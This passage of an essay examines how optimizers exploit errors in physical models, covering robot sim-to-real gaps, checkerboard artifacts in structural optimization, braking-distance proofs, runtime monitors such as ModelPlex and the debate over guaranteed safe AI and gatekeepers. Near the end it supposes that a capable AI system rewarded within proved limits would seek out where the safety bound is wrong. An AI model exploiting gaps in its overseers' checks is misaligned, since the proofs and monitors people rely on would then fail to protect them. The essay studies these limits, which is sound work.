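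### What happens on real robots

In these examples, optimizers gain from a known relaxation, but mostly in calculations. A convincing hardware case would need a policy that scores well under the relaxed contact law, loses its advantage in simulation when only that law is corrected, and then fails in the same way on the robot. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to include all three results, though several come close.

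*HuGo* (2026) used language models to write control programs for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. For each of two tasks, it ran the three programs with the highest success rates in simulation 15 times each on the real robot. Some lost more performance than others. The paper attributes the losses mainly to differences between simulation and the real robot in contact and in how well the robot followed commands. In one task, a box slipped from the robot's grip more often than in simulation, but it had slipped in simulation too, so the programs had not succeeded by relying on an impossibly firm grip.

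*PGDG* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that handles cardboard boxes. In 40 real trials of each of four tasks, most failures came from unexpected slipping. The researchers attribute this mainly to errors in the simulated friction and contact softness, because cardboard compresses and its edges become rounded, whereas the simulated box was rigid. The simulation with the rigid box overestimated success rates, but it correctly predicted that policies trained with the researchers' physics-based data would do better on all four tasks than policies trained with a simpler method.

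Other researchers assume that exploits will occur and design their training accordingly. The method in *ConCent* (2026) infers from one demonstration on a real robot which contacts took place, then trains the policy to reproduce them. This keeps reinforcement learning from exploiting contacts that never occur in reality, but the policy may also miss useful contacts that the demonstrator did not think of.

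In the clearest recent failure, policies for the ANYmal D robot that were optimized in learned simulators fell in every test. The researchers ran these tests in a conventional physics engine, not on the robot. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* reports that the states and commands in the failed policies' simulated runs were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy released with the original method. This helps explain the falls, because optimization had moved the policies to where the simulators had little data. Even when given the true history of a run, the simulators predicted at most 12% of the falls that occurred in the physics engine within the next 0.2 seconds.

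The lack of a complete case is only weak evidence that such exploits are rare. Engineers who see a robot slip usually want to make it work, and few would take the time to rerun the policy under several contact laws to find out why it did well in simulation.

### Checkerboards in structural optimization

Structural engineering has a much better understood example, in which both the physics and the code are correct. In topology optimization, a program divides a plate into thousands of small squares and searches for the stiffest structure it can make by filling some of them with a given amount of material. Early programs often produced regions where full and empty squares alternated like a checkerboard. The full squares touch only at their corners, so a real part with this pattern would have almost no stiffness.

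Alejandro Díaz and Ole Sigmund explained the pattern in 1995, in *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization*. The programs calculated stiffness with the finite-element method, which finds the displacement at points called nodes and interpolates between them. Díaz and Sigmund showed that if each square has nodes only at its four corners, the calculation overestimates a checkerboard's stiffness.

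Heat conduction has the same problem and is easier to work out by hand. Suppose full squares have conductivity 1, empty squares conduct nothing, and the left side of the pattern is hotter than the right. If the temperature falls in a straight line from left to right, heat enters each full square equally through its two left nodes and leaves equally through its two right nodes. Every node in the checkerboard joins two full squares, one on its left and one on its right, so the heat it receives from the left square exactly equals the heat it passes to the right square. The straight-line temperature therefore solves the finite-element equations exactly.

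Each full square therefore conducts as well as it would in a solid plate. Since half the squares are full, the computed conductivity is 0.5. The true value is zero, because no heat can pass through a joint with no width. Forces balance at the nodes in the same way, so the program calculates that the checkerboard has about half the stiffness of a solid plate.

The half-full finite-element checkerboard appears to have a conductivity of 0.5 in every direction, which no real half-full pattern can match. Solid stripes that fill half the plate reach 0.5 along their length but zero across it, and the best half-full pattern that conducts equally in every direction reaches only one third. This gives the checkerboard an advantage when an optimizer is designing for heat or loads from several directions.

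This is numerical error by the definitions used so far. The equations of heat conduction and elasticity are correct for squares that meet at their corners, and they predict that the joints will carry almost nothing. The code solves its finite-element equations correctly and would pass an order test with a smooth manufactured solution. The error comes from using elements too coarse to represent what happens near a corner. Keeping the pattern fixed and dividing each square into smaller elements reduces it:

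| Elements in each square | Computed conductivity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.31 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.24 |
| Exact solution | 0 |

The values fall slowly because the heat crowds into an ever smaller region around each corner. Extrapolation suggests that even a million elements in each square would give about 0.09. An engineer who refined the grid once or twice would see that something was wrong but would still greatly overestimate the conductivity.

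Refining the grid does not help if the optimizer can change the design again, because it can build a finer checkerboard, with one element per square and a computed conductivity of 0.5.

Engineers have two main ways to prevent checkerboards. They can use elements with eight or nine nodes, which usually work because they represent the deformation near a corner better, but which take more computation. They can also apply a filter, which averages information over neighboring elements during the search so that the optimizer cannot easily alternate between full and empty squares. Sigmund developed a widely used filter in the 1990s. With four-node elements, the program still overestimates the stiffness of checkerboards, but the filter keeps the search from producing them. A filter also sets a minimum width for the parts of the structure, which manufacturers often need.

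## Whether the error of a correct model can be bounded well enough for a safety proof

The filters that prevent checkerboards keep a search away from designs for which the model is inaccurate. Engineers can also leave the search unrestricted and account for the model's error in a safety proof. They state how far the real system may differ from the model, then prove that the system stays safe for every difference within that limit. It is hard to find a limit wide enough to cover the actual error but narrow enough to be useful.

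### A crash without a coding error

Suppose a self-driving car follows a truck at 20 m/s. An engineer wants to prove that the car can stop in time if the truck drops its load and the load stops instantly. Ignoring reaction time, a car with speed v and constant deceleration a stops within v²/(2a). The engineer's model assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s², so the stopping distance is 25 m. An optimizer rewarded for following closely produces a gap of 26 m, and the engineer correctly proves that the car in the model stops with a meter to spare.

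If the real brakes deliver only 7 m/s², the car needs 28.6 m and hits the load at 6 m/s. The engineer can allow for this by proving safety for every deceleration from 7 to 9 m/s², which requires a gap of at least 28.6 m. But on a slippery surface that allows only 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m and still crashes.

| Real deceleration | Distance needed | Impact speed, 26 m gap | Impact speed, 28.6 m gap | Impact speed, 40 m gap |
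|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | No impact | No impact | No impact |
| 7 m/s² | 28.6 m | 6.0 m/s | No impact | No impact |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 11.8 m/s | 10.7 m/s | No impact |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 200 m | 18.7 m/s | 18.5 m/s | 17.9 m/s |

In all of these cases the code is correct and the proof is valid. The crashes come from false premises about the brakes or the road, which is the kind of gap between model and world that Smith described. If the proof had to cover ice, the car would avoid all of these crashes, but it would also keep 200 m from the vehicle ahead on a dry road, which few people would accept.

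Optimization makes a false premise more dangerous. A driver who kept a 50 m gap would have been safe in every row but the last, even with a poor estimate of the brakes. But an optimizer rewarded for short gaps shrinks the gap to the minimum the proof allows.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies versions of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a safety model for self-driving cars. It notes that this kind of proof does not establish that the model represents real driving or that the implementation meets the model's conditions.

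### Proofs that allow for a disturbance

A common way to allow for error is to add an unknown disturbance w to the model's equations:

next state = f(present state, command) + w, where w can be anything in a set W.

The proof has to hold for every sequence of disturbances from W, whereas domain randomization trains a controller only on samples from such a range. The disturbance w can be a physical quantity such as a force or a speed, unlike the error in the safe-horizon formula, so the approach also works for deterministic physics.

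Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, use the example of a water tank. A controller measures the water and chooses an inflow, then may have to wait up to ε seconds to choose again. If the tank has a capacity of m liters and contains x liters, an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε liters per second cannot overfill it in that time. With 98 liters in a 100-liter tank and a wait of 4 seconds, the limit is 0.5 liters per second.

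This rule assumes a perfect sensor, valve and clock. Suppose that the sensor can be wrong by u liters, the actual inflow can be up to d times the chosen one, and the clock can run slow by a fraction c. The limit becomes

(m − measured amount − u)·(1 − c)/(d·ε).

With u = 0.5, d = 1.25 and c = 0.1, the limit falls to 0.27 liters per second. In the worst case, the tank already contains 98.5 liters, and about 0.34 liters per second flow in for 4.4 seconds, which fills it exactly.

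The bound must also cover the errors engineers introduce when they simplify the equations to make the analysis manageable. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, tested this with a simulated drone that was 5% heavier than their model of it. They added random errors to its commands, motion and sensors, and fitted disturbance bounds to 100 flights using a linear approximation of the model. With these bounds, the original nonlinear model could reproduce about 90% of flights step by step when the random errors were smallest, but only 70% when they were 16 times as large. After they enlarged the bounds to cover the error of the linear approximation, the model reproduced about 96% of new flights, but the range of permitted positions became 7% to 30% wider.

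### Fitting the bound to recorded behavior

Engineers rarely know the right bound in advance, so they often record the real system and choose a bound just large enough to account for the recordings. A model is conformant if it allows everything the real system can do. Tests can establish conformance only for the recorded behavior, because nobody can observe everything a system might do.

Lützow and colleagues compare three versions of the requirement:

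- Reachset conformance requires each measurement, taken separately, to lie within the range that the model allows at that moment.
- Trace conformance requires the model to be able to produce the whole sequence of measurements in a single run.
- Simulation conformance requires the model to match the system's full state at every step, for example its speeds as well as its positions.

Suppose that in a model, a random disturbance shifts a resting pendulum to the left or right, and the next two measurements both show the new position. A recording of left followed by right is impossible in the model, but it would pass a reachset test because the model allows either position at each measurement. Reachset conformance is still enough for many safety proofs. If no position inside an obstacle is reachable in the model, a conformant robot cannot reach one either.

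The method of Lützow and colleagues has four steps:

1. Take an existing model and choose where disturbances may enter, such as the motor torques or the sensor readings.
2. Record how the real system responds to known commands from known starting states.
3. Compute the smallest disturbance bounds with which the model can reproduce every recording.
4. Calculate how likely the model is to cover a new recording. With n independent recordings and d adjustable bounds, this probability is on average at least 1 − d/(n + 1).

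For the braking car, the only adjustable bound is the lowest deceleration, so d = 1. Suppose the engineer records 200 emergency stops and uses the lowest deceleration among them as the bound. If the next stop is made under the same conditions, each of the 201 stops is equally likely to be the weakest. The chance that the next stop falls below the bound is therefore at most 1/201, or about 0.5%.

Lützow and colleagues also tested the method on recordings of a KUKA KR300, an industrial robot arm. They fitted seven bounds to 200 short movements, each with five measurements a tenth of a second apart, and repeated this for 50 random selections. The trace-conformant models covered about 98% of the movements left out of the fitting, compared with the average of about 97% that the formula guarantees.

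The result supports the theory, but most people would expect more from a safety proof. If the failures were independent, an arm in constant motion would leave the range of its model about every 25 seconds. That would not necessarily cause an accident, but the proof would not apply to what happened next. Higher coverage takes more data. For a pendulum with five adjustable bounds, 500 recordings are enough to guarantee 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%, but 98% coverage takes about 1,160.

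The team also smoothed the robot data before fitting, so the guarantee applies to the smoothed motion. Smoothing could remove a jolt lasting a few milliseconds, such as an impact.

Contact causes further difficulty because the method requires smooth equations. Even a smooth friction law caused trouble for the robot arm, because the friction changed so steeply near zero speed that, in some models, the calculated bound on the linearization error grew without limit over several steps. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) instead use a model that switches between sets of linear equations, for instance when a robot touches something. They fit the uncertainty in both the motion and the switching to recordings, and demonstrated the method on two robots, each with three degrees of freedom.

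### What the recordings may miss

The probabilities in these guarantees apply only if the system is later used under the same conditions as the recordings. Optimization can change those conditions. Suppose that test drivers made the 200 emergency stops and let the brakes cool after each one. An optimizer rewarded for short trips learns to drive fast and brake late at every junction, so the car's brakes run hot and deliver only 6 m/s². The car then needs 33.3 m to stop, although every recorded stop reached at least 7 m/s². The 0.5% estimate does not apply to these stops because the test drivers recorded only stops with cool brakes.

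The optimizer can end up with weak brakes just by searching for short trips, because the driving that produces short trips heats the brakes. The ANYmal D policies that fell in every test had a similar problem, because optimization had taken them far from the recorded walking.

Engineers can reduce the problem by testing the optimized behavior itself and repeating the process:

1. Optimize the controller under the current bound and prove that it is safe.
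2. Run it on the real system, with precautions, and record what happens.
3. If a recording falls outside the bound, widen the bound and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, stop changing the controller and test it on a fresh set of runs.

In the example, the recordings in step 2 would reveal the hot brakes. The engineer would lower the bound to 6 m/s², and the controller would have to keep a gap of 33.3 m. The controller might then drive differently and heat the brakes more or less than before, so the next round would need new recordings.

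In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) propose an iterative method that combines fitting the model with designing the controller. They cite earlier work showing that a controller can perform badly despite a small model error, or well despite a large one. The result depends largely on whether the error affects the motions that the controller uses.

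If the final controller completes n independent fresh runs in step 4 without leaving the bound, the engineer can be 95% confident that it leaves the bound in fewer than about 3/n of runs under the same test conditions. For 300 runs, that is 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. The calculation assumes that the engineer chose the controller before the final runs, because testing many controllers and keeping one that happened to pass would be another round of optimization.

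### Checking the model while the system runs

Recordings cannot show that tomorrow's road will resemble yesterday's. ModelPlex therefore checks the model during operation:

1. Engineers write a model of the control decisions and the physics, and prove that every run from a safe starting state remains safe.
2. ModelPlex states the condition for compliance, which is that one cycle of the model could lead from the previous measured state to the present one.
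3. Through a series of proof steps, it turns this condition into a formula that contains only measured values and known constants.
4. A small program, the monitor, evaluates the formula in every cycle. If the formula is false, the system switches to a safe fallback action. A ground robot might simply stop, as in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016).

The control software needs no proof, because the monitor also checks its commands before the system carries them out. As long as every check passes, the safety proof applies to the real run.

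In the car's model, full braking for t seconds reduces the speed by between 7t and 9t m/s. If the car starts at 20 m/s, its speed after 0.1 seconds should be between 19.1 and 19.3 m/s. On the slippery surface it is 19.5 m/s, so the monitor detects the problem at the first check. By then, the car is 26.6 m from the load and needs 38 m to stop. The fallback is to brake, which doesn't help because the car is already braking fully.

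An earlier tap on the brakes would not have distinguished the two surfaces either, because the tires can deliver a gentle 2 m/s² on both. A monitor can compare the model only with the system's current behavior, and the surface's limit affects that behavior only when the car brakes hard. The fallback has to work in the worst conditions the system may meet, so somebody still has to bound those conditions.

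Mitsch and Platzer describe an additional check, called a prediction monitor, that accounts for physics deviating from the model. It approves a command only if the system would remain safe until the next check despite any deviation up to a stated limit. They write that safety guarantees are impossible if the deviation has no limit.

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) tested ModelPlex monitors on a car in the driving simulator AirSim. Their model describes a route as straight lines and circular arcs between waypoints, with a tolerance of 1 m to allow for imperfect steering and simplified physics. They proved that the car obeys the speed limit whenever it is within the tolerance of a waypoint. The table shows results for three versions of one controller on two courses. The last column is the rate at which the car's motion failed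 the monitor's physics check.

| Course | Controller version | Average speed | Failed physics checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | Slow | 6.3 m/s | 8.2% |
| Medium turns | Medium | 7.2 m/s | 8.5% |
| Medium turns | Fast | 12.6 m/s | 14% |
| Tight turns | Slow | 4.0 m/s | 4.0% |
| Tight turns | Medium | 4.4 m/s | 6.8% |
| Tight turns | Fast | 4.7 m/s | 11% |

On a third course, with wide curves at almost 30 m/s, all three versions failed 66% of the physics checks. The controllers' commands failed far less often, at most 4.7% of the time on any course. The team observed no safety violations in testing. But on the fast course the full guarantee was missing about two-thirds of the time, so the proof does not account for the car's good record there.

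The faster versions departed from the model more often, so an optimizer rewarded for speed would probably make a controller do so too. The experiment compared the model with another simulator, not with a real car, and the proof assumes perfect sensors. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) had earlier run such monitors on robot hardware, but with a simpler model of straight-line motion. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors do not reveal the full state.

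A failed check can also be a reason to correct the model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses monitors to detect when a learning system is operating outside its model. It proposes changing the equations, the control program and the safety proof together, so that the new model has a valid safety proof.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for advanced AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee could be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

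The proposal allows approximate models. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possible effects. The braking proof does this by assuming the weakest deceleration in the range. They also write that the model need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the use.

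Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that formal verification will not produce strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software would not fail from internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the physical landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so removing every bug would leave about 80% of the risk.

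Dickson's other objections concern the world model and how anyone could use it:

- Many threats are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus is harmful, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.
- Even a good model would need detailed data about the starting conditions, and those data are often unavailable.
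- AI might help with the proofs, but major help with modeling would probably arrive only with superintelligence, which would be too late.
- A buyer could check a proof about a machine but could not easily confirm that the machine on the desk matches the one in the proof.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that the biological modeling some proposals need is far beyond the state of the art. Hatfield-Dodds favors using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

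One reader replied to Dickson that proponents had suggested narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. For a fixed list of genetic sequences, such a proof mostly concerns software and hardware and requires no model of the human body. The narrower guarantee is more realistic, but it does not protect against dangerous sequences missing from the list. The reader also objected that Dickson had treated the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues as essentially the same as more extreme ones. Other advocates argue that the past scarcity of such proofs is weak evidence about the future, because AI systems are becoming much better at mathematics and society will soon face more capable attackers.

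Both sides accept that a proof applies only as far as its model does, but they disagree about how often anyone can find a bound that is both true and useful. I think such a bound is most likely where engineers can measure the important quantities, keep the system within tested conditions and fall back on a safe action in time. The water tank meets these requirements. They are much harder to meet for a chatbot whose answers affect people's beliefs, because nobody has a comparable bound on how people will respond. Rewarding a capable AI system for results within the proved limits would add to the difficulty, because the system would tend to find the places where the bound is wrong.

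Proving properties of software has become much easier since 2024. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This counts against the view that AI would help with verification only after it was too late. But the result concerns programs, whose instructions have exact definitions, and Dickson expected models of the physical world to be the main difficulty.

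The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has the best-known program based on the proposal. Dalrymple led the program when it began in 2024. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks it.

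The program has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than expected, so there was less reason to pay a team to develop special AI systems for the program. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to general tools for modeling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the new director, Ammann, wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann's plan still includes monitors that check whether new observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment, much as ModelPlex does.

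ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the program's current web page. It is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, though first-round projects will continue to their scheduled end. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity, so the decision is not evidence that guarantees for physical systems had failed. But the program, which is due to end in late 2027, will provide less evidence than planned about whether such guarantees can succeed.
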